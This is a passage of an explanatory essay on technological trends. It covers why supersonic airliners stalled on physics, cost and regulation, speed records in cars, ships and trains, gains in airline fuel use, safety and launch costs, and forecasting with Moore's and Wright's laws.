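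Long, narrow wings can produce lift with little drag below the speed of sound, but above it, creating lift also creates shock waves, which long wings make worse. A rule of thumb from Dietrich Küchemann, an aerodynamicist whose work shaped Concorde's wing, puts the best achievable ratio of lift to drag at about $4(M+3)/M$ at Mach number $M$. That gives 10 at Mach 2 and less than 8 at Mach 3.3, and the limit stays between 4 and about 12 at useful supersonic speeds. Concorde's ratio was about 7.

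With round numbers for cruising flight, the comparison works out as follows.

| | Concorde | Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2,150 km/h | 900 km/h |
| Weight halfway through the flight | 140 t | 280 t |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 7 | 17 |
| Thrust needed | 20 t | 16.5 t |
| Fuel per hour per tonne of thrust | 1.2 t | 0.6 t |
| Fuel per hour | 24 t | 9.9 t |
| Fuel per km | 11.2 kg | 11.0 kg |
| Seats | 100 | 400 |
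| Fuel per seat per 100 km | 11.2 kg | 2.7 kg |

Concorde burned almost the same amount of fuel per kilometre as the 747, which carries four times as many people. Concorde's engines used twice as much fuel per hour for the same thrust, but the aircraft flew 2.4 times as far in that hour, so the engines used slightly less fuel per kilometre. Its fuel use per passenger was higher because its lower lift-to-drag ratio raised fuel use by a factor of 2.4, and its greater weight per seat doubled it again. Concorde weighed more per seat partly because it needed more fuel for each tonne it carried, and had to lift that fuel as well. The calculation leaves out take-off and the climb through Mach 1, both of which used a lot of fuel on Concorde.

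### Heat

Air that comes to rest against an aircraft heats up. If the surrounding air has temperature $T$ (in kelvins), the air that stops reaches about

$$T_0 = T\,(1 + 0.2\,M^2)$$

At cruising altitude $T$ is about 217 K, or −56°C. An ordinary airliner at Mach 0.85 warms that air to −25°C. At Concorde's Mach 2 it reaches about 120°C, and at the SR-71's record speed, about Mach 3.3, more than 400°C. Because the temperature rise is proportional to the square of the Mach number, each equal increase in speed adds more heat than the one before.

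Ordinary aluminium alloys gradually weaken in long use above roughly 130°C, so Concorde's designers stopped at Mach 2. Lockheed built the SR-71 largely of titanium, which was expensive and difficult to work. The air entering a jet engine also gets hotter as the aircraft flies faster. The hotter this air is, the less fuel the engine can burn before its turbine overheats, and somewhere above Mach 3 an ordinary turbojet stops producing useful thrust.

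A different engine, the ramjet, works well at those speeds because it compresses air by its forward motion alone, but it produces no thrust when standing still. The X-43A used a relative of the ramjet in which the air stays supersonic as it flows through the engine, and it needed a bomber and a rocket to bring it up to speed. Jets replaced propellers because they could do everything propellers did and also go faster, but no engine yet has the same advantage over the turbojet.

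### Sonic booms and the overland ban

A supersonic aircraft sends out shock waves from its nose, wings, engines and tail. These merge into two sudden compressions on the way to the ground, according to *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposal for new rules on such flights. People hear this sonic boom as a loud crack or a clap of thunder. Concorde's boom raised the air pressure by about 2 pounds per square foot (psf), only a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, but did so almost instantly. The boom follows an aircraft along its whole route in a strip about 80 km wide, so one flight from New York to Los Angeles would be audible across about 300,000 square kilometres.

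The FAA banned civil flights above Mach 1 over the United States in 1973. Aerospace America, a magazine for aerospace engineers, traces the ban to public complaints about annoyance and damage from military tests. The FAA said at the time that it didn't mean to ban speed itself. Researchers hadn't found a level of sonic boom that people would accept, and no one could reliably control how much of the boom reached the ground. Other countries adopted similar bans.

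Airport noise was another obstacle. In 1978 the FAA announced that it would not certify any future supersonic aircraft that exceeded the airport noise limits for ordinary airliners. Engines suited to Mach 2 are narrow and have a fast exhaust, which makes them loud at take-off. The FAA began to revise its noise rules in 1986, proposed new limits in 1990 and withdrew them in 1994 for lack of research. During those years, a company planning a supersonic airliner couldn't know what noise standard it would have to meet.

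### Fewer buyers

Oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, two years before Concorde carried its first paying passengers. On the figures above, a transatlantic crossing of 5,500 km takes about 610 kg of fuel per seat in a Concorde and 150 kg in a 747. Every $100 increase in the price of a tonne of fuel therefore adds $61 to the cost of a Concorde seat and $15 to that of a 747 seat. More than a dozen airlines had taken options on over 70 Concordes, but nearly all dropped out in 1973. Only British Airways and Air France, the national airlines of the countries that built it, ever operated it on their own account.

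Each doubling of speed also saves less time than the one before. On a 5,500 km flight, going from 450 to 900 km/h saves six hours, doubling the speed again saves three, and a third doubling saves an hour and a half. The time spent getting to and through the airport stays the same.

The speed record depended on armed forces rather than airlines. After 1945 almost every record-holder was a military jet or a government-funded research aircraft. Governments wanted speed to intercept bombers or outrun defences, but by the 1960s missiles could do much of this work. In 1960 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane at an altitude its operators had thought safe, and the following year the United States cut its Mach 3 bomber, the B-70, back to a research project. Long-range missiles could deliver weapons at over 20,000 km/h, and satellites could photograph any country without risking a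 pilot. The YF-12A, which set the 1965 record, was a prototype interceptor that never went into production.

Later combat aircraft were designed for manoeuvrability, range or low visibility to radar. The F-35, which many countries now fly, has a top speed of about Mach 1.6, or 1,700 km/h, which is slower than the fighter that held the record in 1957.

### Was it physics, economics or regulation?

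Faster aircraft were physically possible, but physics determined how much each increase in speed would cost. Two years after the YF-12A set its speed record, the X-15 flew more than twice as fast. The SR-71 may also have been able to fly slightly faster than its official record. Brian Shul, one of its pilots, wrote that he passed Mach 3.5 over Libya in 1986 to avoid a missile.

Regulation can't explain why the speed record stopped rising, because the overland bans applied only to civil aircraft. It better explains why airliners didn't get faster, and advocates of supersonic travel often treat the 1973 ban as the main cause. Without overland routes, manufacturers could expect to sell far fewer aircraft, so they would have to recover more of the development cost from each one.

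Several events are hard to fit to that account, though. The US Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner, the 2707, in 1971, before either the federal ban or the oil shock, although the prospect of booms and bans had already weakened the case for it. The Soviet Union allowed its supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, to fly overland between Moscow and Alma-Ata, but it carried passengers for only about seven months in 1977–78 because it was unreliable and burned too much fuel. Concorde was the only supersonic airliner crossing the Atlantic for 27 years, with no ban over the ocean, yet no airline ordered more of them and no manufacturer built a successor during that time.

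In 2001 Boeing offered airlines the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown at up to Mach 0.98, about 15% faster than existing jets but without causing a sonic boom. Airlines preferred to have the same technology in an aircraft that flew at the usual speed and used less fuel, so Boeing dropped the Sonic Cruiser and built the 787.

Cost therefore seems to have mattered most, and physics made supersonic flight expensive. The bans on supersonic flight over land shrank a market that was already poor. They might have been decisive for an airliner that was close to profitable, but there is little evidence that any 1970s design was close.

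Faster aircraft ran hotter, made more noise and burned more fuel. After the jet airliner, manufacturers could sell further increases in speed only to customers who would pay extra for speed alone. They worked instead on other measures, such as fuel use, fares and safety, which kept improving. With transistors, by contrast, every buyer of chips gained from each step while Dennard's rule held.

### What people expected in the 1950s and 1960s

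In the essay on Moore's law quoted earlier, Kevin Kelly retells a famous story about US Air Force researchers who in 1953 plotted the speeds of the fastest vehicles in history and extended the curve. It reached orbital speed within about four years, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The forecast worked because the researchers had included every kind of vehicle, so rockets could continue the trend. The same method would have failed badly for aircraft alone, and it would also have failed for all vehicles if the researchers had extended the curve a few more decades.

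By the 1960s, officials and manufacturers widely assumed that supersonic travel was coming. The FAA expected airlines to buy about 500 American supersonic airliners by 1990. Boeing placed the 747's cockpit above the main deck so that the aircraft could load freight through its nose, since many in the industry thought supersonic jets would soon take most of its long-distance passengers. Both forecasts were natural extrapolations from recent progress. Airliners had gone from piston engines to jets in a few years, and supersonic fighters were already common.

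John Platt, a physicist at the University of Chicago, disagreed in *The Step to Man*, an article published in *Science* three months after the YF-12A's record. Platt (1965) argued that many of the century's exponential curves were about to bend into S-curves. He knew that 2,000 mph (3,200 km/h) airliners were "on the drawing boards" and that rocket planes had passed 4,000 mph, but he still wrote that how long the acceleration could go on was "an easy question to answer, because it is finished".

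Platt argued first that there was no further regime of travel to move into. People leave the ground for the air at around 100 mph and leave the air for orbit at about 17,000 mph, a step that astronauts had already taken. Second, civilians could already reach almost any point on the globe in less than a day, whereas sailing around the world had once taken months. He doubted that cutting the day to six hours, or to one hour by rocket, could ever make as great a difference again. In most plans and operations, he argued, travel time was "no longer the most significant variable".

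Platt was right about travel, and his reason would have held even if the supersonic airliners had arrived. He also expected particle accelerators to level off. Their energy had risen tenfold every seven years for 35 years, reaching 50 billion electronvolts for a machine then under construction. Another 35 years at that pace would have brought a 100,000-fold increase. The Large Hadron Collider, today's most powerful accelerator, reaches 6.8 trillion electronvolts per beam, about 140 times the energy of that earlier machine. Cost was a large part of the reason growth slowed, as Platt had predicted.

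His prediction eventually failed for computers. They had improved by a factor of about 100,000 in 20 years. Their designers told him that they could foresee a further factor of 10 or 100, but they did not seem to expect another 100,000 in the next 20 years, because signals inside a computer can't travel faster than light. Nordhaus's rates for the cost of a calculation imply a roughly 330-fold improvement from 1965 to 1985, which is more than the designers foresaw but far less than the old trend. But the same data imply that computers improved more than a million-fold further from 1985 to 2006.

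The speed of light did limit computers, but the limit depended on the distance between a computer's parts, and Moore had just described how that distance would shrink. Platt also thought it "a little hard to see" how much further difference even a dramatic increase in computing power could make to people's lives. His similar argument about the usefulness of faster travel held up well, but this one failed because people found uses for cheaper computers that nobody was asking for in 1965, while a faster aircraft still only carried people from one place to another.

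### The supersonic revival

The United States may soon lift its ban on supersonic flight over land. On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and replace it with a standard based on noise. The FAA announced its proposal on 30 June 2026. Under it, a civil aircraft could fly at any speed as long as its boom raised the pressure at the surface by no more than 0.11 psf, about an eighteenth of the rise Concorde caused. Operators who showed this by measurement or modelling would no longer need permission for each flight.

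The order requires the FAA to finalise the standard by 6 June 2027. The FAA planned to propose a second rule, on take-off and landing noise, before the end of 2026 and to finish both rules by the middle of 2027 (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight*). A bill on supersonic flight was also before Congress in the summer, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026).

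There are two ways to keep a boom from bothering people on the ground. One is to fly only slightly faster than sound. Air is warmer near the ground, and sound travels faster in it, so shock waves bend upwards as they descend. If the aircraft flies more slowly than the speed of sound at ground level, they turn back before they arrive. In a standard atmosphere without wind, the limit is

$$M = \sqrt{\frac{288}{217}} \approx 1.15$$

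where the two numbers are the air temperatures at the ground and at cruising altitude. That is about 1,220 km/h, a third faster than today's airliners, and would take a little over an hour off the cruise between New York and Los Angeles. Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, plans to use this method over land. Its small demonstrator, the XB-1, first broke the sound barrier in January 2025. Its planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7 over the ocean, but the company has yet to fly one.

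The other way is to shape the aircraft so that its shock waves never merge into a sharp boom. NASA's X-59, a research aircraft with a very long, thin nose, is meant to produce a soft thump instead. It first flew on 28 October 2025, at 230 mph. NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026) reports that it passed Mach 1 on 5 June 2026. A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the conditions for its main mission, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026).

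By the end of October, the X-59 had made more than 40 flights and reached Mach 1.53, and the team was preparing to measure its sound (AIN, *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary*, 2026). NASA took ownership of the aircraft from Lockheed Martin on 18 November (D'Urso, *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 QueSST After Acceptance Review*, 2026). NASA still has to fly it over towns and find out what residents think of the noise, information the FAA lacked in 1973.

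The proposed rule may suit the first method better than the second. Aerospace America points out that the rule limits pressure at the ground, not loudness or annoyance. A gradual rise in pressure sounds quieter than a sudden one of the same size, so an aircraft like the X-59 could be quiet enough for the people below and still exceed the 0.11 psf limit.

The new rules and quieter booms don't change the lift-to-drag ratio at supersonic speed. Modern engines and lighter materials should make Overture cheaper to run than Concorde, but it would still use considerably more fuel per seat than an ordinary airliner of its generation. It would also be slower than Concorde. If Overture entered service in 2030 at twice the speed of the Boeing 707 of 1958, the cruise speed of the fastest airliner on sale would have grown by about 1% a year over 72 years.

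## Have other measures of transport kept improving?

Cars, ships and trains also went through speed plateaus, some of which ended. Several other measures of flying kept improving after the air speed record stopped rising in 1976. The risk of dying in a crash improved fastest, halving about every nine years.

### The land speed record

A French electric car set the first land speed record in 1898, at 63 km/h. The present record of 1,228 km/h belongs to ThrustSSC, a British jet car that broke the sound barrier in October 1997. Between those dates the record grew by an average of 3.0% a year, but very unevenly:

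| Period | Record (km/h) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1898–1947 | 63 to 634 | 4.7% | 15 years |
| 1947–1963 | 634 to 656 | 0.2% | over 300 years |
| 1963–1965 | 656 to 967 | 17% | 4 years |
| 1965–1983 | 967 to 1,019 | 0.3% | over 200 years |
| 1983–1997 | 1,019 to 1,228 | 1.3% | 52 years |
| Since 1997 | 1,228 | none | |

Until 1963, every car that held the land speed record was driven through its wheels, which can push only so hard before they slip. Jet cars don't depend on grip, and once they took over, the record went from rising 1.8 mph a year to rising 164 mph a year, according to AI Impacts (2019). The record for wheel-driven cars has risen by only 0.2% a year since 1947, reaching 745 km/h in 2018.

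Jet cars are hard to make faster partly because of the forces on their wheels. At ThrustSSC's speed, the rim of a wheel 80 cm across undergoes an acceleration of about 30,000 times gravity, which rises with the square of the speed. Each attempt also depends on finding sponsors, because nobody needs to drive this fast.

A forecaster in 1963 would have seen a 16-year plateau, and one in 1983 would have seen an 18-year plateau, both of which were about to end. The current plateau has lasted 29 years.

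### Crossing the Atlantic

AI Impacts also collected the fastest Atlantic crossings that could have carried a live person, using online sources that it did not verify. The table shows some of them, together with the liner *Mauretania*.

| Crossing | Year | Speed (km/h) | Growth per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus's second voyage | 1493 | 11 | |
| Steamship *Oregon* | 1884 | 34 | 0.3% |
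| Steamship *Mauretania* | 1909 | 48 | 1.4% |
| First non-stop flight | 1919 | 196 | 14% |
| Lockheed Constellation | 1945 | 533 | 3.8% |
| SR-71 | 1974 | 2,906 | 5.8% |

The first non-stop flight across an ocean equalled about 350 years of progress at the earlier rate. Aircraft had already flown at 200 km/h in 1913, but they lacked the range for the crossing. Someone who followed only ships would therefore have missed the change, and seeing all of it required following the range of aircraft as well as their speed.

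No aircraft has beaten the SR-71's time of just under two hours from New York to London. The trip took passengers about four and a half days on the *Mauretania*. Since the late 1950s it has taken them about seven hours by jet, though Concorde took three and a half.

AI Impacts suggests that airlines cared less about making the fastest crossing than shipping companies, which had competed for it openly. The fastest crossing it found by a subsonic airliner was made in 1979 by an aircraft built in 1965, and the captain seems to have tried it more or less on a whim.

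### Trains

Japan's first high-speed trains ran at 210 km/h in 1964, and China's reached 350 km/h in 2008. That is growth of 1.2% a year, or a doubling every 60 years. China's fastest trains run at 350 km/h today, after several years at lower speeds. The railway lowered the limit to 300 km/h to save energy and running costs. It did so three weeks before the fatal 2011 crash that Fortune (2017) links to the cut.

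China's next high-speed train, the CR450, is meant to carry passengers at 400 km/h. Xinhua's *China completes design finalization of world's fastest high-speed train* (2026) reports that the train passed its design review on 5 December after 600,000 km of trials, in which one prototype reached 453 km/h. That is slower than the 574.8 km/h that a French train reached on conventional rails in 2007. The CR450 still needs a type certificate and a production licence before its makers can mass-produce it.

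The People's Daily, in *CR450动车组完成设计定型 全球最快高铁列车迈向量产* (2026), reports that the train uses about as much energy at 400 km/h as its predecessor does at 350, because engineers cut its running resistance by 22%. A rough check, with drag rising as the square of the speed, supports this:

$$\left(\frac{400}{350}\right)^2 \times 0.78 \approx 1.02$$

So the engineers used nearly all of the improvement to increase speed. At the old speed, the same design would use about a fifth less energy. The railway plans further tests on a new line of about 290 km between Chengdu and Chongqing, where the extra 50 km/h would save at most six minutes.

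Maglev trains, which float above their track on magnetic fields, can go faster. One in Japan carried people at 603 km/h in 2015. But the Shanghai maglev, which once ran at 431 km/h in daily service, has had a limit of 300 km/h since 2021.

Japan is building a 500 km/h line from Tokyo to Nagoya. The operator has given up its 2027 opening date, and Jiji Press's *JR Tokai to Delay Release of Maglev Line Opening Schedule* (2026) reports that the operator can't name a new one this year. A dispute over a 9 km stretch of tunnel held up work there for almost nine years. 楊's *靜岡縣點頭！磁浮新幹線終獲准動工 沿線居民反應兩極* (2026) cites Yomiuri Shimbun's estimates that the stretch will take at least another ten years and that the line will cost 11 trillion yen, twice the 2014 budget.

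Chinese laboratories have reported much higher test speeds. In December 2025 the National University of Defense Technology accelerated a one-tonne vehicle to 700 km/h in two seconds on a 400-metre track, which it calls a world record for its type (NUDT, 2025). Another laboratory reported 800 km/h in 5.3 seconds the day the university announced this result, according to Yicai Global's *China Sets New Maglev World Speed Records*. The first test is poor evidence about future passenger trains because it implies an acceleration of about ten times gravity. An American rocket sled on rails had already reached 10,326 km/h in 2003.

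### Fuel and fares

In *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft*, Hameed and Rutherford (2025) of the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), an environmental research group, modelled the fuel use of nearly all jet airliners delivered between 1960 and 2024. They measured fuel per tonne-kilometre, counting each passenger as 100 kg and using standard seat densities, so for passenger aircraft the result closely tracks fuel per passenger-kilometre.

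The average new aircraft of 2024 burned 43% less fuel than that of 1970, a decline of about 1.0% a year, which would halve fuel burn every 67 years. An earlier ICCT analysis found that efficiency, measured by fuel per seat-kilometre, had roughly doubled since 1960, with substantial gains in only two of the five decades.

The later study shows the same unevenness. Fuel burn fell by 3.4% a year in 1980–84, hardly changed between 1995 and 2004, fell by 3.5% a year in 2015–19 and then rose slightly in 2020–24. The gains depend on new aircraft types, which typically burn about 15% less fuel than the ones they replace. At that rate, the whole market must move to a new generation every 16 years to sustain a long-run decline of 1% a year. Only four new types or variants entered service in 2020–24, compared with 32 in 1995–99. Boeing and Airbus don't plan to replace their most popular aircraft until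 the mid-2030s, so Hameed and Rutherford expect weak progress for another decade unless governments intervene.

This explanation fits the late 1990s poorly, because there were many new aircraft types then but average fuel burn barely fell. This was probably partly because airlines were buying more small regional jets, which burn more fuel per tonne-kilometre than larger aircraft.

Airlines can also use less fuel per passenger by filling more seats. In 2024, emissions per tonne-kilometre of traffic fell by 3.7%, but emissions per tonne-kilometre of capacity fell by only 1.6%, according to IATA's *2024 aviation emissions efficiency gains vs. rising totals*. Airlines now fill about 83% of their seats, so filling the rest would increase passengers per flight by at most 20%.

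Fares have fallen somewhat faster than fuel use. The average US domestic fare rose from about $290 in 1995 to $380 in 2024, while consumer prices roughly doubled. Adjusted for inflation, the fare fell by a little over a third, or 1.5% a year, a rate that would halve it every 45 years. These figures leave out charges for bags and seat selection, which were rare in 1995, so the true decline is smaller.

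### The risk of dying on a flight

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated the chance that a passenger who boards a commercial flight will be killed in an accident or attack. The table uses their worldwide figures from MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* and adds the rates of change between the midpoints of the periods.

| Period | Boardings per death | Fall in risk per year | Time to halve |
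|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 7.6% | 9 years |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 5.5% | 13 years |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 7.3% | 9 years |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 10.7% | 6 years |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 7.3% | 9 years |

Flying became 39 times as safe in just under half a century, with no sign of a slowdown. Barnett, who calls this "an aerial version of Moore's Law", credits collision-avoidance systems, training, and the work of regulators and accident investigators. These improvements add up, since a warning system that prevents one type of crash keeps doing so while investigators work on the next.

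But recent figures depend on very few accidents. In the two safer groups of countries, where the risk was about 1 in 80 million, 153 passengers died in 2018–2022, 123 of them on one Chinese flight. Three crashes in South Korea, the United States and India between December 2024 and June 2025 killed about 460 passengers. Even if boardings in these countries were 50% higher in 2023–2027 than in 2018–2022, those crashes alone would roughly double the risk. One bad period doesn't end a trend this long, but it will take years to tell whether the risk is still halving every decade.

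### The cost of reaching orbit

Launch costs fell very quickly, then changed little for decades before falling again. In today's dollars, Vanguard, an American rocket of the late 1950s, cost nearly $1 million per kilogram. The Saturn V, which first flew about ten years later, cost about 1/170 as much, so the cost halved roughly every 16 months. From 1970 to 2010, launches usually cost $10,000–20,000 per kilogram, more than the Saturn V. Data on all rockets from CSIS, a Washington think tank, show a gradual decline from 1957 to 2005 rather than a complete plateau, and a steeper decline afterwards.

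Jones (2018), in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*, compared NASA's Space Shuttle, at $54,500 per kilogram, with SpaceX's Falcon 9, at $2,720. This twentyfold difference is somewhat overstated. The Falcon 9 figure divides a launch price of $62 million by a payload of 22,800 kg, but the rocket can lift that much only if SpaceX discards the booster, and the price was for launches on which the booster lands. The payload on those launches is about 17,000 kg, which puts the cost nearer $3,600 per kilogram, or one fifteenth of the Shuttle's.

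Rocket launch costs have fallen by 96% since 1960, or about 5% a year, according to a 2026 study by Alessio Terzi and colleagues at the University of Cambridge. Their main result is a learning rate of 21.2%, meaning that the cost fell by that much every time the total mass ever launched doubled, according to Space.com's *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960*. At a constant learning rate, costs fall faster when the total mass grows faster. The mass launched per year grew by 4% a year between 2000 and 2019 and has grown by 31% a year since 2020, according to the University of Cambridge. If the total also grew at those rates, costs would fall by 1.3% and 9% a year respectively. Cheaper launches in turn attract more payload.

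Terzi gives two reasons for the renewed progress. During the Cold War, governments used their own national rockets regardless of cost, but later commercial customers cared more about price. SpaceX then made boosters reusable. Fuel accounts for less than 1% of the price of a Falcon 9 launch, so most of the old cost came from throwing the rocket away. Much cheaper launches were physically possible during the plateau, but rocket makers had little reason to pursue them.

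### Smil's argument

Vaclav Smil, a Canadian scholar of energy and technology, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* that chips have given people false expectations of everything else. Performance in energy, materials and transport, he writes, mostly improves by 1.5–3% a year, and costs fall at similar rates. His examples include American corn yields (2% a year since 1950), indoor lighting (2.6% a year from 1881 to 2014) and the fuel economy of new American cars (2.5% a year from 1973 to 2014). Transport gives a mixed result when set against his range:

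| Metric | Period | Change | Rate per year | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental travel speed (Smil) | 1900–1958 | 35 to 885 km/h | 5.6% | 12 years |
| Land speed record | 1898–1997 | 63 to 1,228 km/h | 3.0% | 23 years |
| High-speed train service | 1964–2008 | 210 to 350 km/h | 1.2% | 60 years |
| Fuel burn of new airliners | 1970–2024 | down 43% | 1.0% | 67 years |
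| US domestic air fares, real | 1995–2024 | down 36% | 1.5% | 45 years |
| Death risk per boarding | 1968–77 to 2018–22 | down 97% | 7.7% | 9 years |
| Cost of reaching orbit | 1960–2025 | down 96% | 5.0% | 14 years |

Fares and the land speed record improved at rates just within Smil's range of 1.5–3% a year. Fuel burn and train speed improved more slowly, while safety and launch costs improved much faster. Smil is right that none of these measures comes close to the 35% a year implied by a two-year doubling, but his range is too narrow for transport.

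An average can also fall within the range by accident. Smil notes that travel speed has hardly changed since the Boeing 707. Extending his series to 2026 gives an average of 2.6% a year, but speed grew at twice that rate for 58 years and then did not grow at all for 68.

Smil contrasts slow progress with Moore's law, but 2% a year is exponential growth too, with a doubling every 35 years. (Over a few decades, growth this slow looks much like a straight line, so the data often can't show which it is.) The difference from computing lies in the growth rate $r$ and in the distance between the present level $y$ and the limit $L$. Together they determine how long a trend could last at its current pace:

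$$T = \frac{\ln(L/y)}{r}$$

The best power stations of 2000 turned about 60% of their fuel's energy into electricity. Smil estimates that efficiency had improved by 1.8% a year over the previous century. Efficiency can't exceed 100%, so it could have kept improving at that rate for at most 28 more years. Shrinking the lines on a 1975 chip from 25,000 atoms wide to a single atom would have increased density by a factor of 625 million. That would take 58 years if density doubled every two years. Both limits are far beyond what engineers can reach in practice, but chip density was improving about 20 times as fast as power station efficiency, and could have continued for about twice as long from 1975 as efficiency could from 2000.

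### When speed stopped paying

For airlines, higher speed was at first a way of cutting costs. An aircraft costs its owner a certain amount per hour for crew, maintenance and financing, and the faster it flies, the more kilometres it covers in that hour. If those hourly costs are $H$ and fuel per kilometre costs $f(v)$ at speed $v$, then

$$\text{cost per km} = \frac{H}{v} + f(v)$$

An imaginary airliner that costs $10,000 an hour to run, excluding fuel, costs $22 per kilometre at 450 km/h and $11 at 900 km/h. At 80 cents a kilogram, a 747's fuel costs about $9 per kilometre, so the faster aircraft would be cheaper even if the slower one used no fuel. Flying at Concorde's speed would save only another $6.50 per kilometre, while fuel for the same number of seats would cost $28 more if fuel use per seat rose as much as it did between the 747 and Concorde.

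Beyond that point, airlines could cut costs only by other means, such as saving fuel or filling more seats. Until 1978 the US government controlled domestic fares, so American airlines competed partly by offering newer and faster aircraft. Deregulation let them compete on price, which gave them another reason to cut costs. Airlines also had reason to improve safety, which didn't require faster aircraft, because regulators pressed for it and passengers would not fly with an airline they thought dangerous.

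The number of airline passengers has grown roughly tenfold since the mid-1970s, although airliners are no faster than they were in 1976. This growth mattered far more than speed to anyone planning airports or estimating oil demand. A forecaster in 1976 who tracked only speed could have predicted future speeds correctly and still wrongly concluded that aviation had finished developing. Tracking only fuel burn would also have been misleading, because it barely improved between 1995 and 2004, while the risk of dying on a flight kept falling.

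## How common are plateaus, and how accurate are extrapolations?

Computing and transport alone can't show how often technological trends last. Anyone who picks examples by hand can find a Moore's law or a stalled speed record to suit their argument, so researchers have compiled larger collections. Those built from cost data suggest that steady exponential improvement is common and fairly predictable. But a survey of performance metrics, most of them records, found that the metrics spent almost half of the time on plateaus.

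### Exponential improvement outside computing

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) covers the inflation-adjusted cost and yearly production of 62 products, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Costs tended to fall by a constant percentage a year in all of these groups, although the exponential fit ranged from very good to rather poor.

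*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) started with 66 cost series, mostly from the same database, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant decline. Five of these fell at a continuous rate of 36% a year or more: DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, DRAM and laser diodes. The rest fell by about 12% a year or less, including polyester fibre (12%), solar modules (10%) and electric cookers (2%). Many technologies therefore improve exponentially, as computing does, but very few improve as fast.

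*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* sorts US patents into 1,757 kinds of technology and uses them to estimate how fast each improves. According to ITIF (2020), an American technology policy institute, the estimates for 1976–2015 range from 1.9% a year for hair removal and wrinkle treatment to more than 200% for network management software. More than 60% of technologies improved by less than 12.5% a year, the rate at which performance doubles about every six years. These are average rates inferred from patents, so they can't show whether a technology improved steadily or stopped partway.

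### Does progress follow time or production?

A forecaster who extends a trend like Moore's law assumes that costs will fall by the same percentage each year, however much anyone produces. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, based on the cost of building aircraft. Under Wright's law, the unit cost $c$ depends on cumulative production $x$, the number of units ever made:

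$$c = B\,x^{-b}$$

Each doubling of $x$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$. According to Our World in Data, the price of solar panels fell by 20% per doubling for more than four decades, which gives $b \approx 0.32$. Rocket launches have a similar learning rate of 21.2%.

The economist Devendra Sahal noticed in 1979 that the two rules coincide when production grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a continuous rate $g$, then $x$ is proportional to $\exp(gt)$, and the cost is proportional to $\exp(-bgt)$. So the cost falls exponentially over time at the rate

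$$r = b\,g$$

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) measured all three quantities separately for 51 products. If Sahal was right, the columns for $r/g$ and measured $b$ should match.

| Product | Fall in cost, $r$ | Growth of cumulative production, $g$ | $r/g$ | Measured $b$ | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 49.8% | 58.2% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 44% |
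| DRAM | 44.6% | 63.4% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 38% |
| Solar modules | 12.1% | 31.8% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |
| Beer | 3.6% | 14.6% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 15% |
| Wind turbines | 3.8% | 35.7% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 5% |

They match well except for wind turbines, whose production grew very unevenly.

Hindcasts (forecasts made using only old data, then compared with what happened next) rarely distinguish between the two laws because production of most products in the database grew roughly exponentially, so time and experience rose together. Cumulative production also grows more steadily than annual production, since one year adds little to a large total. For isopropyl alcohol, the standard deviation of the growth rate was 7.4 percentage points for annual production and 0.2 points for cumulative production.

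Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas this way. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined time with experience fitted past data well but forecast badly, a sign of overfitting. Errors varied about ten times as much between products as between formulas, so the choice of formula mattered little.

Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law using the true figures for future production, and it still did only slightly better than Moore's. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, which can be very uncertain. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) gives a 90% range of 18,000 to 290,000 terawatt-hours for the world's yearly solar electricity generation in 2050. The top of that range is four doublings above the bottom. If cumulative capacity differed by as much, a 20% fall in price per doubling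 would make panels about 60% cheaper in the high case than in the low one.

The laws give different forecasts when production stops growing at its old rate. If the growth of cumulative solar production halved from 31.8% to 15.9% a year, extending the time trend would put the cost in ten years at 30% of today's level, while Wright's law would put it at 55%.

The few tests that distinguish between the laws give conflicting results. A correlation between production and cost doesn't prove that experience lowers costs, because cheaper products also sell more. Data from the Second World War help with this problem, since military need rather than low prices drove demand for weapons. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* reports that weapon prices fell as wartime production grew, and fell more slowly once the war ended and demand shrank, as Wright's law predicts.

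Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) found the opposite in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, which studied 28 kinds of technology using record-breaking products from many designs and factories. Coccia (2019), in *Technological Parasitism*, quotes their conclusion that Moore's exponential law "appears to be more fundamental" for such data. Both findings could be right. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied workers who were getting better at building a fixed design. New designs can come from research that doesn't depend on how many units of the old one a factory has made.

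### How far off is an extrapolation likely to be?

Farmer and Lafond set out to give forecasts an honest margin of error. In their model, the logarithm of cost, $y$, falls by an average of $r$ each year, but a random shock $n$ raises or lowers it as well:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} - r + n_t$$

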